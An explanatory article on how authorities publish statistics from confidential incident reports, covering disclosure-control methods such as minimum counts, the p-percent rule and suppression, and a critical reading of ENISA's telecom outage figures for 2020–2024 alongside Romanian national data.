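# Public statistics made from confidential incident reports

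## How a confidential report becomes a public figure

Safety and security regulation commonly includes incident reporting, a legal duty to tell an authority when something has gone wrong, such as a telephone network failing, a hospital injuring a patient or a self-driving car hitting something. In many of these systems, the law keeps the individual report (a confidential filing) from the public. The authority uses the filings to publish either aggregates (counts, sums or shares computed over many filings) or a list of single incidents with parts blanked out. Examples are the telecom outage reports of the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA), the same agency's statistics for energy, health and other critical sectors, the crash files for automated vehicles from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and California's yearly report on critical AI safety incidents,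 first due in January 2027.

### Why authorities keep reports secret and publish anyway

The usual argument for secrecy is that people write fewer and vaguer reports when they expect them to end up in a newspaper or a courtroom. A change in Danish law came close to testing this. Until 2001, Danish pilots who reported safety problems had no protection if the press asked for the report or a prosecutor used it. A law that took effect that August made reporting compulsory, barred the authorities from disclosing reports, and ruled out prosecuting people on the basis of what they had filed. Over the next two years, reports of operational problems, the kind pilots file, rose by more than 75 percent, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper for an international air navigation conference. These numbers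 don't show how much of the rise came from secrecy, because the law made all three changes at once and a duty to report would raise the count by itself.

Companies worry about competitors as well. An incident filing can hold customer numbers, the names of suppliers, and details of how a system works and where it is weak. Statisticians who collect business data have long faced this problem. Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control*, the manual of the European statistical offices, that a company may refuse to answer next time, or answer falsely, if it finds that a rival can read its figures off a published table. Making the answer compulsory does not remove the problem, because a distrustful company can still send poor information.

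A report of a cyberattack may also describe a security vulnerability that has not been fixed. *Title 6, Domestic Security*, the part of the United States Code that covers cyber incident reports, therefore leaves it to the head of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to develop principles on when and how to share details of vulnerabilities.

There are still good reasons to publish figures from confidential reports. In *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, a memorandum from the inspector general of the US health department, Maxwell (2025) writes that outside reporting is supposed to hold hospitals accountable and help others learn from the harm. ENISA says one purpose of incident reporting is to identify trends. Lawmakers and budget offices also need to know whether a problem is growing. In Denmark, the reports revealed many cases with a potential risk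 of a runway incursion (an aircraft, vehicle or person on a runway where it should not be), which led the aviation authority and service providers to act. Although the reports were secret, the authority published a yearly summary of them and a short account of what it had done in response.

Congress wrote both halves of the bargain into the same statute. Under *Title 6, Domestic Security*, CISA must keep to rules on how it handles each filing and must also publish quarterly reports of "aggregated, anonymized observations, findings, and recommendations". The public has yet to see what the compulsory filings would yield. On November 10, 2026, the final rule was still waiting for White House review, as Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reported. (CIRCIA is the law's abbreviation.)

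### From the event to the figure

Information is lost or changed at every step between an event and a published figure. Someone must first notice the event, decide whether it is serious enough to report, and file a report. Officials then review the report, assign it to a category, add it to the others, check whether the resulting table would reveal confidential information, and publish the table.

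Data on how many incidents go unrecorded or unreported are unusually good for hospitals, because inspectors could start from patients' records instead of the hospitals' reports. Maxwell's office started with 299 harm events that medical reviewers had found among 770 patients who left the hospital in October 2018 and were covered by Medicare, the US public insurance program mainly for older people. Hospitals answered questions about 266 of those events and had recorded 94 of them in their own tracking systems. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 to an outside body, and they had reported 5.

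Much of the drop from 299 to 5 is lawful, since the rules covered only a minority of harms. The last step is the worrying one, though fifteen events is a small sample and the inspectors counted a hospital's answer of "don't know" as a failure to report. Two of the unreported events had contributed to a patient's death.

HHS OIG's companion report, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, attributes much of the missed harm to narrow definitions. Staff often did not regard the event as harm, or it was not their practice to record events of that type. The missing incidents are therefore the ones that looked normal to staff, not a random sample of all incidents.

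The reporting threshold is the size or severity above which a company must report an incident. The public figure leaves out everything below it, so a table can show zero even when there were hundreds of small failures. Companies have to judge whether incidents near the threshold count, and they can get this wrong in their own favor without lying. For example, one hospital did not report an infection because its staff believed the patient had arrived with it, but the inspectors' physicians found that it had developed more than three days after admission.

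Companies also file these reports early, when they know least about the incident. NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, requires an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72. The number of users affected will be an estimate and the cause may be a guess, and both end up in the public statistics unless somebody later corrects the entry. The company also chooses how to describe its own failure.

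Reviewing officials can catch some of this by asking questions, rejecting filings that fall short of the threshold, and merging two filings about the same power cut. How much they catch depends on how many officials there are. Because rejecting and merging filings lowers the count, a year with thorough review can have a lower count than a year with careless review.

An official then has to code each incident into a category. Suppose that a storm cuts the power to a telephone exchange, and the backup battery fails because a technician skipped an inspection. That is a natural event, a system failure and a human error. If the table has one row per cause, the official has to pick one, and the table omits the chain of causes that an engineer would want to know about.

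Totalling incidents requires choosing how to weight them. A count gives a ten-minute outage the same weight as a three-day one. If the damage is summed instead, one disaster can outweigh a hundred ordinary failures and determine the trend for the whole year. Shares can also mislead, since the share of incidents that are attacks rises when equipment becomes more reliable, even if attacks are no more frequent. The published figures can contain very little detail. The Danish authority received 3,617 reports in 2002, and its breakdown for the conference consisted of four percentages: about 69 percent operational, 24 percent air traffic, 6 percent technical and 1 percent airport.

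When officials check what a table reveals, they have to hide or merge the cells with few incidents. Those cells contain the rare events, which are often the ones readers most want to know about. Publication comes months after the earliest incidents, and by then the companies may have changed the systems that failed.

### Tables of totals and files of single records

At the end of this chain an authority can release one of two products, and they fail in different ways.

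A table of totals lets readers answer only the questions that the authority anticipated. If officials tabulated outages by cause and separately by month, readers can't tell whether storms caused more outages in January than in June. Outsiders also can't check how the reports were coded. But a well-made table gives a curious reader little that would help uncover confidential details.

Microdata is a file of single records, with one row for each incident and a column for each fact about it. The authority protects it by redaction, which means blanking out a field, such as the free-text description, and publishing the rest. Readers can sort and count the records and look at the odd cases. But they can also match the remaining fields against other information, and a date, a town and an unusual detail are often enough to work out whom a record concerns, which is called re-identification. Britain's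 Office for National Statistics (ONS) advises that a file meant for unrestricted release will "almost certainly" need disclosure controls, so that nobody can identify a person or a business.

Hundepool and colleagues use the Community Innovation Survey, a European survey of companies with ten or more employees, to show how much detail may have to be removed before researchers can access individual records. The statisticians assumed that someone trying to identify companies would have a public business register listing each company's name, industry, region, staff numbers and turnover. So they merged the regions into whole countries, made the industry codes coarser, and reduced company size to three classes. An expert who reviewed the data still suggested removing the column for the country of the head office. The statisticians also had to consider extreme values, because people in an industry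 can recognize a company with an enormous research budget even without its name.

### Hiding persons and hiding companies

"Anonymized" can mean that an authority has hidden the people involved, such as the patient, pilot, driver or engineer. It can also mean that the authority has hidden the organization that reported and, where several countries pool their reports, it may hide the country too. If officials delete the patient's name from a hospital's infection report but leave the hospital's name, they have hidden the person but not the institution, whereas a national total of infections hides both.

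Legal language makes the confusion worse. In the British statistics act of 2007, "personal information" covers anything that could reveal the identity of a person or an organization, as *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* (2026), the Government Analysis Function's guidance for British government statisticians, explains. So a British statistician who promises not to disclose personal information has promised to protect companies too. The country's Data Protection Act, by contrast, covers data about people.

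An authority's reasons for promising to conceal a person's identity differ from its reasons for concealing a company's, and so does what readers lose. People have a claim to privacy and, under a system like Denmark's, to protection from punishment for their honesty. A company's claim rests on trade secrets, security or simply the agreement that got it to report. Readers usually lose little by not knowing which nurse was on duty. If they cannot find out which hospital had the infections, however, they cannot avoid it or put pressure on it. Figures that conceal the company can still be used for learning and policy, but not to hold a particular company to account.

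### How a total can point to one company

Adding filings together often fails to hide who sent them. In the simplest case, described by Hundepool and colleagues, a table lists the turnover of mining companies by region, and one region has only one mining company. A nearby rival that knows this can read the company's turnover from the table.

Methods for preventing such accidents are called statistical disclosure control. They were developed for censuses and business surveys, but the UK Government Analysis Function's *An introduction to Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* describes its guidance as good practice "for all government data collections and outputs". Incident filings are in one respect harder to protect than survey answers. In a survey of 1 percent of businesses, a snooper cannot be sure that a given company is in the data. Data that an office collects in the course of its work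 usually cover nearly everyone eligible, as the Government Analysis Function notes in its guidance on such data, so anyone who experienced a large outage can assume that there is a filing about it.

The most basic precaution is a minimum cell count. Officials publish a cell only if enough companies contributed to it, commonly at least three. With two contributors, either one can subtract its own figure from the total to get the other's. British law is stricter for some business statistics. Under the Statistics of Trade Act 1947, officials may not even disclose how many returns they received on the production of an article if there were fewer than five. Officials must group filings by company before applying the minimum, because one company could account for all ten incidents in a cell.

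A published total can reveal one company's figure even when many companies contribute to it. If one of a region's 51 mining companies accounts for 99 percent of the turnover, the total is very close to that company's own turnover. A dominance rule therefore marks a cell as unsafe if its *n* largest contributors make up more than *k* percent of the total. The British guidance gives two examples, *n* = 1 with *k* = 75 and *n* = 2 with *k* = 90.

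Hundepool and colleagues prefer the p-percent rule, which starts from what a competitor could calculate. Let *X* be the published total of a cell, *x*₁ the largest contribution and *x*₂ the second largest. The second-largest company knows its own figure, so it can subtract it and conclude that the largest contribution is at most *X* − *x*₂. That estimate is too high by whatever the remaining companies contributed. If they contributed very little, the estimate is very good. The cell is therefore unsafe when

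$$X - x_1 - x_2 < \frac{p}{100}\,x_1$$

The handbook gives an example of a cell that passes a dominance rule but still reveals a close estimate of one company's contribution. The cell totals 100,000, and its two largest contributions are 50,000 and 49,000. It passes a rule that blocks cells in which one contributor has more than 90 percent of the total. But the second company can subtract its own 49,000 from the total and learn that the first has at most 51,000, which is only 2 percent above the true figure. With *p* at 10, the cell fails because the remaining 1,000 is less than 10 percent of the largest contribution. British statisticians typically choose a *p* between 5 and 25. They keep the exact value secret because knowing it helps a snooper narrow the estimate.

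Sums need these concentration rules, but plain counts can disclose information through their pattern of zeros. In an example from the handbook's chapter on *Frequency tables*, every married person in an invented district works full time, so the table discloses the working hours of anyone there who is known to be married. Similarly, if the banking row of an incident table has zeros under every cause except "attack", anyone who remembers a bank's outage can learn its cause, however many banks are in the row.

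Blanking out an unsafe cell is called suppression. If the table includes totals, a reader can recover a single hidden value by subtracting the visible cells from the total. Officials therefore have to hide at least one more cell that is safe to publish on its own, which is called complementary (or secondary) suppression. The Government Analysis Function expects up to three extra suppressions for each unsafe cell.

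### Five companies, twelve incidents

In an invented example, a small country's five telephone companies, A to E, file twelve outage reports in the first quarter, and the regulator adds them up by cause. It measures the damage in user hours lost, ENISA's unit for outages, by multiplying the number of users affected by the hours the outage lasted. The regulator applies a minimum of three companies per cell and a *p* of 10. The table below shows its internal figures before any suppression.

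| Cause | Incidents | Companies, with thousands of user hours lost | Total (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failure | 5 | A 200 (two incidents), B 150, C 90, D 60 | 500 |
| Human error | 3 | B 70, C 50, D 40 | 160 |
| Natural event | 3 | A 110, C 90, D 60 | 260 |
| Malicious action | 1 | E 240 | 240 |
| All causes | 12 | five companies | 1,160 |

Readers could still identify company E even though the regulator would leave out the column with the company letters. In February the newspapers reported that 20,000 of E's customers had no service for twelve hours, which E blamed on a technical fault. Anyone who multiplies the two numbers gets 240,000, finds a row with one incident and exactly that figure, and learns that somebody attacked E.

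The cell fails both tests, since it has one contributor and nothing is left after subtracting E's share. The regulator hides it, along with a second row, because readers could otherwise subtract the other three rows from the total of 1,160,000 user hours and get 240,000. It chooses human error, the smallest of the safe rows. Readers can then work out only that the two hidden rows together hold four incidents and 400,000 user hours. That combined figure would be safe if it were a cell. Company B, which has the second-largest share, could subtract its own 70,000 and conclude that the largest contributor lost at most 330,000 user hours, more than a third above the true figure. The companies other than E and B account for 90,000, well above the minimum of 24,000 under the p-percent rule.

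If each cell had to cover at least five companies, the regulator could publish only the total, because no single cause affected all five companies.

The regulator publishes the second-quarter figures in July. They cover fourteen incidents, three of which were attacks, on companies A, B and C. Each cell contains at least three companies and passes the p-percent rule, so the regulator does not withhold any figures. To help readers, it adds a year-to-date column, which also passes every test.

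| Cause | January–March, published in April | April–June, published in July | January–June, published in July | What a reader gets by subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System failure | 5 incidents, 500 | 4 incidents, 420 | 9 incidents, 920 | 5 incidents, 500 |
| Human error | hidden | 4 incidents, 210 | 7 incidents, 370 | 3 incidents, 160 |
| Natural event | 3 incidents, 260 | 3 incidents, 150 | 6 incidents, 410 | 3 incidents, 260 |
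| Malicious action | hidden | 3 incidents, 310 | 4 incidents, 550 | **1 incident, 240** |
| All causes | 12 incidents, 1,160 | 14 incidents, 1,090 | 26 incidents, 2,250 | 12 incidents, 1,160 |

A reader can subtract the second-quarter figure, 310, from the six-month figure, 550, to get the first-quarter figure, 240, which reveals E's attack. Each table was safe when the regulator looked at it alone. Statisticians call this disclosure by differencing, and suppression generally does not protect against it. It can also happen without a second official release. If someone uses a freedom-of-information request to obtain a total for all the companies but one, subtracting that from the published total gives the missing company's figure.

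An agency can fix this by taking into account what its earlier releases hid. *Technical Notes*, an appendix to a manual on disclosure for US federal agencies, says that an agency that suppressed a figure must also not publish any change calculated from it. It also recommends hiding the same cells in final tables as in preliminary ones. In the invented case, the regulator would have to leave human error and malicious action blank in the January–June column, even though the number for attacks now comes from four companies.

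It could avoid the blanks by merging the two rows permanently, but the table would then no longer distinguish sabotage from clumsiness. It could also ask E for written consent to publish. British statisticians' preferred method for tables of counts is controlled rounding, which rounds every number to a multiple of five and keeps the columns adding up. This works well against readers who try to recover a hidden count by subtraction, but it suits large tables. In a small one, twelve incidents split 5, 3, 3 and 1 might become 5, 5, 0 and 0, with a total of 10.

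### Comparing one year with the next

Suppose the regulator gets all of this right for several years, and the annual number of outages rises from 12 to 15. To judge whether the networks have become worse, readers also need to know the exposure, which is the amount of activity in which incidents could occur, such as miles driven, flights flown or users served. If the companies had 3 million users in the first year and 5 million in the last, the rate fell from four outages per million users to three. Readers can't calculate this rate if an authority publishes the count without the exposure.

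Even a correct rate can rise because people have become more willing to report. Swiss aviation incident reports have been increasing since 2019, and Swissinfo's *Significantly more civil aviation incidents logged in Switzerland* lists a better reporting culture and increased commercial air traffic among the main reasons. Dividing the number of reports by the number of flights would adjust for the increased traffic but not for the change in reporting culture.

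A break in series is a change of rule, scope or definition that makes earlier figures not comparable with later ones. It can be caused by a lower reporting threshold, a new list of causes, or a law that brings in a new group of companies. The Danish rise of 75 percent spans such a break, because it compares voluntary reports with the compulsory ones that replaced them. It therefore does not show whether flying in Denmark had become more dangerous.

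## ENISA's yearly reports on telecom outages

ENISA has published figures on large telecom outages since 2012, which makes its yearly report the oldest of the four publications. Each edition covers one calendar year and gives the number of incidents, their causes, the services affected and the total damage. It does not identify the companies or countries that had outages.

### From operator to national authority to ENISA

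The law behind the reports has changed twice. A 2009 reform of EU telecom law introduced Article 13a, which took effect in 2011 and required operators to report serious incidents to a national authority. Article 40 of the European Electronic Communications Code replaced it. Member states had to write the code, a 2018 directive, into national law by the end of 2020. Article 40 extended reporting to breaches of confidentiality and to internet-based messaging and calling services such as WhatsApp and Viber. On October 18, 2024, the NIS2 directive repealed Article 40 and put telecom companies under the same rules as the companies in ENISA's statistics for energy, health, finance and other critical sectors. The report covering 2024 still follows the old rules.

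Operators report to the telecom authority of their own country, not to ENISA. The authority may warn other countries, and may inform the public if it thinks disclosure is in the public interest. Early each year, it sends ENISA and the European Commission a summary of the most serious cases.

Each country decides which incidents operators must report, and how. *Technical Guideline on Incident Reporting under the EECC* (Dekker and Vytogianni, 2021) describes three unnamed countries to show the range. One authority mainly wants reports of large outages. It accepts them by email, fax, phone or post, days after the event, and does not put them into a database. Another requires a brief report within hours and a full one within weeks, and studies them for common causes. A third also collects reports of fairly small incidents, including some at critical infrastructure that caused no outage. The reports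 behind ENISA's statistics therefore vary greatly in detail.

The thresholds for reporting an incident to ENISA are the same across the EU. A national authority should report an outage that lasted more than an hour and affected more than 15 percent of the country's users of a service. Longer outages qualify with fewer users, down to 1 percent for those over eight hours. An outage also qualifies if it caused the loss of at least 1 million user hours, for example by leaving half a million people without service for two hours. This second test excludes outages that affected fewer than 25,000 connections or lasted less than an hour. Authorities should also report smaller incidents that mattered for another reason, such as cutting off an island or preventing people from reaching the emergency number 112. They may also report incidents that meet none of these tests, so the number of incidents in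 ENISA's reports depends partly on how many each authority chooses to send.

The summaries go into CIRAS, ENISA's incident database, without the name of the country or the provider. National authorities can search the database, so this hides both names from other regulators too. Lule (2024) explains in *Telecom Security Incidents 2022* that leaving out these names makes the process less sensitive for operators. ENISA's public online tool also hides the country and the operator. Personal identities are hardly an issue, because the form asks about networks, not individual employees or customers.

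In some cases, a determined reader can probably identify the operator by finding a newspaper article about the outage. *Telecom Security Incidents 2020* (Gogou and Dekker, 2021) briefly describes six of that year's incidents. In one of them, a software error in equipment at an international center cut off cable internet across a whole country for 130 minutes. The comment on another mentions "huge" media coverage.

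### What the form records

The form starts with the type of incident. Almost all reports concern outages, as the table below shows for 2024. The counts come from *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, 2025).

| Type | Example | Incidents in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| A. Service outage | An excavator cuts a cable | 178 |
| B. Other impact on a service | An attacker intercepts unencrypted calls | 4 |
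| C. Impact on other systems | Malware infects an operator's office computers | 1 |
| D. Threat or vulnerability | Someone discovers a weakness in encryption | 1 |
| E. Impact on redundancy | One of two parallel undersea cables breaks | 2 |
| F. Near miss | An attacker ends up in a decoy network | 1 |

The authority then chooses a root cause, meaning whatever started the chain of events. The four main categories are system failures, human errors, natural phenomena and malicious actions. Squirrels chewing through a cable count as a natural phenomenon, and an employee's mistake during maintenance counts as a human error. But if generators break down because the operator forgot to put them on the maintenance plan, the guideline treats the breakdown as a system failure. The authority can also flag an incident as a third-party failure if it began outside the operator's control, say at a contractor.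 Separately, it lists one or more technical causes, such as "power cut" or "software bug".

System failures and human errors can be hard to tell apart. In one of the cases that Gogou and Dekker printed, planned maintenance went wrong and took down fixed and mobile internet services. The root cause listed is "system failure", but the comment underneath attributes the outage to "a cascade of human errors". Faulty software changes are especially hard to classify. In 2020, authorities classified 60 percent of them as human errors and 40 percent as system failures.

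Both numbers behind user hours lost, the users affected and the length of the outage, can be rough. For fixed lines, the authority counts the lines that stopped working. For mobile networks, it estimates the number of users from normal use, so if a base station that serves 1,000 people in an average hour is down for an hour, the authority records 1,000 users affected. Operators that sell capacity to other companies may not know how many end users lost service. The length of the outage includes only the time when customers are affected. If a storm cuts the power from midnight to 6 a.m., a mobile network's backup batteries run out at 4, and service returns at 7, the outage lasted three hours.

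Counting lost user hours works for outages but not for much else. An hour without a messaging app counts as much as an hour without any way to call an ambulance. The illegal tapping of more than 100 mobile phones, mostly those of government members and senior officials, is one of the guideline's examples of a serious incident, but it would add no lost user hours.

### The figures for 2024

National authorities reported 188 incidents for 2024, the most in any year so far and 32 more than for 2023. User hours lost fell by 55 percent.

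| Root cause | Incidents, 2023 | Incidents, 2024 | Million user hours, 2023 | Million user hours, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | 96 | 113 | 3,439 | 548 |
| Human errors | 32 | 35 | 181 | 402 |
| Natural phenomena | 12 | 25 | 72 | 605 |
| Malicious actions | 16 | 15 | 214 | 184 |
| Total, as published | 156 | 188 | 3,906 | 1,743 |

Natural phenomena did the most damage in 2024, although they caused only 25 of the incidents. Eight incidents involving floods led to the loss of 318 million user hours, up from 6 million the year before. Heavy wind accounted for 277 million. These two figures overlap to an unknown extent, because ENISA counts all of an incident's lost user hours under each of its technical causes.

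The malicious actions that did damage in 2024 were mostly physical. Arson caused the loss of 93 million user hours, cut cables 61 million and cable theft 30 million, which add up to the category's total of 184 million. Denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a network with traffic, make up 48 percent of malicious incidents since 2012, but they evidently did little harm by this measure in 2024.

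ENISA has collected 1,930 incidents since 2012. Authorities classed 1,245 of them as system failures, 376 as human errors, 186 as natural phenomena and 114 as malicious actions, which leaves nine without a category.

### Did the networks become more resilient?

Naydenov and colleagues write in their summary that better outage management and sturdier systems are only "a plausible hypothesis" for the fall in user hours lost. In their conclusions, they write more confidently that telecom infrastructure and processes are likely becoming more resilient.

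The breakdown by root cause makes this hard to accept as an explanation of the fall. In millions of user hours, the change from 2023 to 2024 was

$$\text{system failures:}\quad 548 - 3{,}439 = -2{,}891$$

$$\text{other three causes:}\quad (402 + 605 + 184) - (181 + 72 + 214) = 1{,}191 - 467 = +724$$

So the damage from all causes other than system failures grew to about two and a half times its 2023 level. If networks had become better at coping with trouble in general, storms and mistakes would probably have done less damage too. Of the three other causes, only malicious actions did less damage than before, and the drop was just 30 million.

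The fall is even narrower than the category of system failures. Damage from incidents involving a faulty software change or update went from 2,731 million user hours to 524 million, a drop of 2,207 million. That is slightly more than the entire net fall of 2,163 million. If we subtract these incidents from each year's total, the rest went up a little:

$$3{,}906 - 2{,}731 = 1{,}175 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1{,}743 - 524 = 1{,}219$$

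Botched software changes accounted for about 15 percent of incidents in both years, or roughly 23 incidents in 2023 and 29 in 2024, so they did not become rarer either. Their average damage, however, fell from about 117 million user hours to 18 million. Operators may have become faster at undoing bad updates, or one or two updates in 2023 may have hit enormous services while none did in 2024. With so few incidents, a couple of extreme ones would be enough to explain the drop. Readers cannot distinguish between these explanations using the published totals. The user hours of each year's five largest outages, or of the median outage, would help a lot.

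Some evidence supports ENISA's view. System failures that did not involve a software change led to the loss of between 708 and 889 million user hours in 2023, but only 365 million in 2024. (The 2023 figure is a range because up to 181 million of the user hours lost to software that year may belong under human errors.) It also seems a bit unfair to hold a year of bad floods against the operators. But withstanding floods is a large part of a telephone network's resilience, and the damage from human errors, which was unrelated to the weather, more than doubled.

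Very large incidents, generally outages with at least 1 million user hours, have instead become more common. Their number had fallen for several years, and Malatras, Bafoutsou and colleagues (2022), in *Telecom Security Incidents 2021*, took that as a sign of improving resilience, as did Lule in the next edition. It then rose from 62 in 2021 to 77 in 2023 and 92 in 2024, so by the standard of those two editions, resilience got worse. Naydenov and colleagues report this increase but base their case for resilience on user hours.

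### Breaks in the series

The number of incidents has risen over the past decade, but the user hours lost in 2024 were back to about the level of ten years earlier. Naydenov and colleagues infer from this that European networks may be becoming more robust.

But ENISA also warns in a footnote, as it did in the three earlier editions, that most countries have lowered their reporting thresholds in recent years. When a country lowers its threshold, its authority learns of more small outages and can pass more of them on. That raises the number of reported incidents but hardly changes the user hours. Lower thresholds would therefore produce the same pattern that ENISA attributes to resilience.

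The figures for 2024 suggest that this accounts for some of the increase. Minor incidents rose from 26 to 44, making up 18 of the 32 additional incidents. On ENISA's usual scale, a minor outage causes at most 100,000 lost user hours and has no aggravating circumstances, such as an effect on emergency calls. The 44 minor incidents would then have caused at most 4.4 million lost user hours, about a quarter of one percent of the year's total.

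ENISA also changed its EU-wide thresholds in 2020, when it updated its guideline for the new law. The same update added internet-based messaging and calling services, which caused a much bigger break in the statistics than the new thresholds did. ENISA had no reports about these services for 2020, but they accounted for 4 percent of incidents in 2021, 26 percent in 2022, 22 percent in 2023 and 23 percent in 2024.

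These services have so many users that a single failure can account for most of the user hours lost in a year. If a messaging app with 250 million users in the EU stopped working for four hours, 1 billion user hours would be lost, more than the total for all outages reported for 2020. The last column of the table below gives the total minus the messaging and calling services.

| Year | Incidents | Million user hours lost | From messaging and calling services | Remainder |
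|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 170 | 841 | none | 841 |
| 2021 | 168 | 5,106 | 4,449 | 657 |
| 2022 | 155 | 11,209 | 10,025 | 1,184 |
| 2023 | 156 | 3,906 | not given | unknown |
| 2024 | 188 | 1,743 | not given | unknown |

The 1,743 million user hours lost in 2024 cannot be soundly compared with either of the earlier figures. The total for 2022 was far higher, while Gogou and Dekker had described losses as stabilizing at around 900 million a year. But the 900 million excludes messaging services, which made up nearly 90 percent of the 2022 total. Readers would need the two missing entries in the last column to tell whether traditional phone and internet services have become more or less reliable since 2022.

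For 2021, three countries reported the same EU-wide outage of an internet-based service in three different ways, and Malatras and colleagues call the year's results skewed. Under the guideline, each authority should count only the users in its own country. It is unclear whether all three did so, and if they didn't, the year's total may include the same people more than once. Withholding the company's name also achieves little here, because anyone who remembers the news of 2021 can make a good guess at which service failed across the whole EU.

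None of these editions adjusts the damage for exposure (in this case, the number of users), even though national authorities need that number to apply the percentage thresholds.

### Errors that readers can see

Naydenov and colleagues give two different figures for third-party failures in 2023. They report 52 in the summary and conclusions, which makes the 65 in 2024 an increase of 25 percent, but 38 in the chapter on root causes, which makes the increase more than 70 percent. A regulator deciding whether to tighten the rules for suppliers might react quite differently to these two increases.

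There are smaller inconsistencies as well:

- The six incident types for 2024 add up to 187, not 188.
- Faulty software changes cost either 515 or 524 million user hours in 2024. The larger figure is the sum of the amounts listed under system failures and human errors, so it is probably the right one.
- Either 25 or 26 EU member states took part.
- The 65 third-party failures are 37 percent of all incidents according to the text, but 65 out of 188 is 35 percent. The published share fits if somebody divided by the 178 service outages instead.

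Some errors in these editions are easy to resolve. Lule gives the damage from malicious actions in 2022 as 435 million user hours in one place and 425 million in another, and only 425 million fits the published total. The long series is also consistent. The 1,586 incidents up to 2022, plus 156 and 188 in the next two years, make exactly 1,930, and the cumulative counts for each root cause grow by the right amounts. The database may therefore be more reliable than the text written from it, but outsiders can't confirm this without seeing the underlying records.

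ENISA does not seem to have published an edition on 2023, where readers could have checked whether there were 52 third-party failures or 38. The 2023 figures, including the baseline for the 55 percent fall, are known mainly because Naydenov and colleagues compare them with those for 2024. An edition on 2025 does not appear to have come out by early December 2026 either. This could just be a delay, since the edition on 2022 took until March 2024, although those on 2020, 2021 and 2024 each came out the following July. The switch to NIS2 may also be a factor.

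### Romania's figures under its own name

Some national authorities publish their own totals. ANCOM, Romania's telecom regulator, counted 861 incidents in 2024, more than four times as many as ENISA received from all its reporting countries. The Romanian incidents caused the loss of 154 million user hours, compared with 512 million in 2023.

The difference in counts comes from the thresholds. The average Romanian incident amounted to about 179,000 user hours, far below the 1 million that ENISA's guideline requires under its absolute test. All 861 incidents together totalled 154 million user hours, so at most 154 of them can have reached 1 million, and probably far fewer did. The average incident also affected only 20,915 users, according to ANCOM's report on the following year, which is below the guideline's minimum of 25,000 connections for that test. Most of Romania's incidents therefore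 probably never reached ENISA.

National totals are also hard to compare with each other. Portugal's regulator, Anacom, counted 87 incidents in 2025 (lisboeta.news, *Anacom reports a 6% increase in security incidents in 2025, reaching 87*, 2026), while Romania's counted 938. The Portuguese incidents lasted about 37 hours on average and the Romanian ones about 11, which suggests that many outages in the Romanian count would be too small to be included in the Portuguese one. The totals therefore don't show that Romanian networks fail more than ten times as often.

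The two sets of categories do not match, either. ANCOM attributed 798 of the 861 incidents in 2024 to external causes such as power outages, cut cables and unauthorized works, and only 40 to system errors. In ENISA's figures for the same year, system failures make up 60 percent. This is partly because national authorities sometimes file power cuts under system failures when they report to ENISA. Power cuts account for 160 million of the 548 million user hours in that category.

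ANCOM also presents its figures as evidence of greater resilience, and its case is somewhat better than ENISA's. Between 2024 and 2025, the total number of users affected fell from 18.0 million to 14.4 million, even though there were more incidents. Extra reports of small outages can't explain that fall, because they can only increase the total. They could explain why the average number of users per incident fell by 27 percent, so the lower average alone would prove little. The steep drop in user hours from 2023 to 2024 is also weaker evidence, because 2023 was an unusually bad year. By ANCOM's count, the outages of 2023 lasted more than 6,500 hours in total, twice as long as those of 2022.

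ENISA does not disclose which country each incident came from, so outsiders cannot match the Romanian figures to the European ones. Romania's losses fell by 358 million user hours in 2024, equal to about a sixth of the fall in ENISA's total, but outsiders cannot tell how much of Romania's decrease is included in ENISA's data. The European total can also move in the opposite direction from a country's own figures. Incidents from natural phenomena rose from 12 to 25 in ENISA's figures while falling from 45 to 15 in Romania.

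It is reasonable to hide the country in descriptions of single incidents. Where only two or three companies run mobile networks, a reader who knows the country and date of a big outage can nearly identify the company. The risk is much lower for yearly totals. ANCOM publishes Romania's totals under the country's name and breaks them down by county, without naming operators in its summaries. In 2025, for instance, there were 95 incidents in Vaslui and 5 in Botoșani. Romanian readers can see where outages are concentrated and that power supply problems caused more than 60 percent of them. They can also see whether that share falls now that a 2024 ANCOM decision has set requirements for backup electricity. ENISA's readers cannot follow the effect of any country's rules in this way.

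## ENISA's statistics for energy, health, finance and other critical sectors

Hospitals, power companies, railways, banks and many others must now report serious incidents to national authorities, as telephone companies already did, and ENISA combines the results into EU-wide figures. These figures are harder to interpret than the telecom ones because they cover many sectors and incidents reported under several laws, the newest of which took effect at different times in different countries.

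### How the duty to report spread

The 2014 eIDAS regulation extended incident reporting to trust services, such as electronic signatures, electronic seals (an organization's equivalent of a signature), timestamps and website certificates. Providers had to report serious breaches to a national supervisory body, which sent ENISA a summary once a year. According to ENISA, the NIS Directive introduced similar rules in 2018 for operators of essential services in sectors such as energy, transport, finance and health.

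NIS2 replaced the NIS Directive and brought trust services and telecoms under the same law. It covers 19 critical sectors, according to ENISA's *2025 Consolidated Annual Activity Report* (2026). Finance also has a more specific law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA).

The reporting threshold is vaguer than the one for telecom outages, which is measured in users and hours. Under *Article 23 Reporting obligations* (2022) of the European Union's NIS2 directive, an incident is significant if it caused, or could have caused, severe disruption or financial loss for the company or considerable damage to others. The European Commission had to write more precise criteria for cloud companies, online marketplaces and certain other digital businesses, but it does not have to do so for energy and health. Two hospitals in different countries could therefore judge the same failure differently.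 ENISA's *Incident Reporting*, a leaflet for companies, warns that countries can set their own details.

An organization has a month after its 72-hour notification to file a final report. If attackers target a hospital on March 28, that report may not be due until the end of April, so the first-quarter figures may be based on the hospital's first guess about the cause.

### What countries send and what the public sees

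Every three months, each country must send ENISA a summary with "anonymised and aggregated data". Every six months, ENISA must present its findings to the NIS Cooperation Group (the member states, the Commission and ENISA) and the CSIRTs network (the national teams that respond to computer security incidents). On paper, ENISA receives only totals, not the filings themselves. If it had only totals, it could not tell when two countries had reported the same incident.

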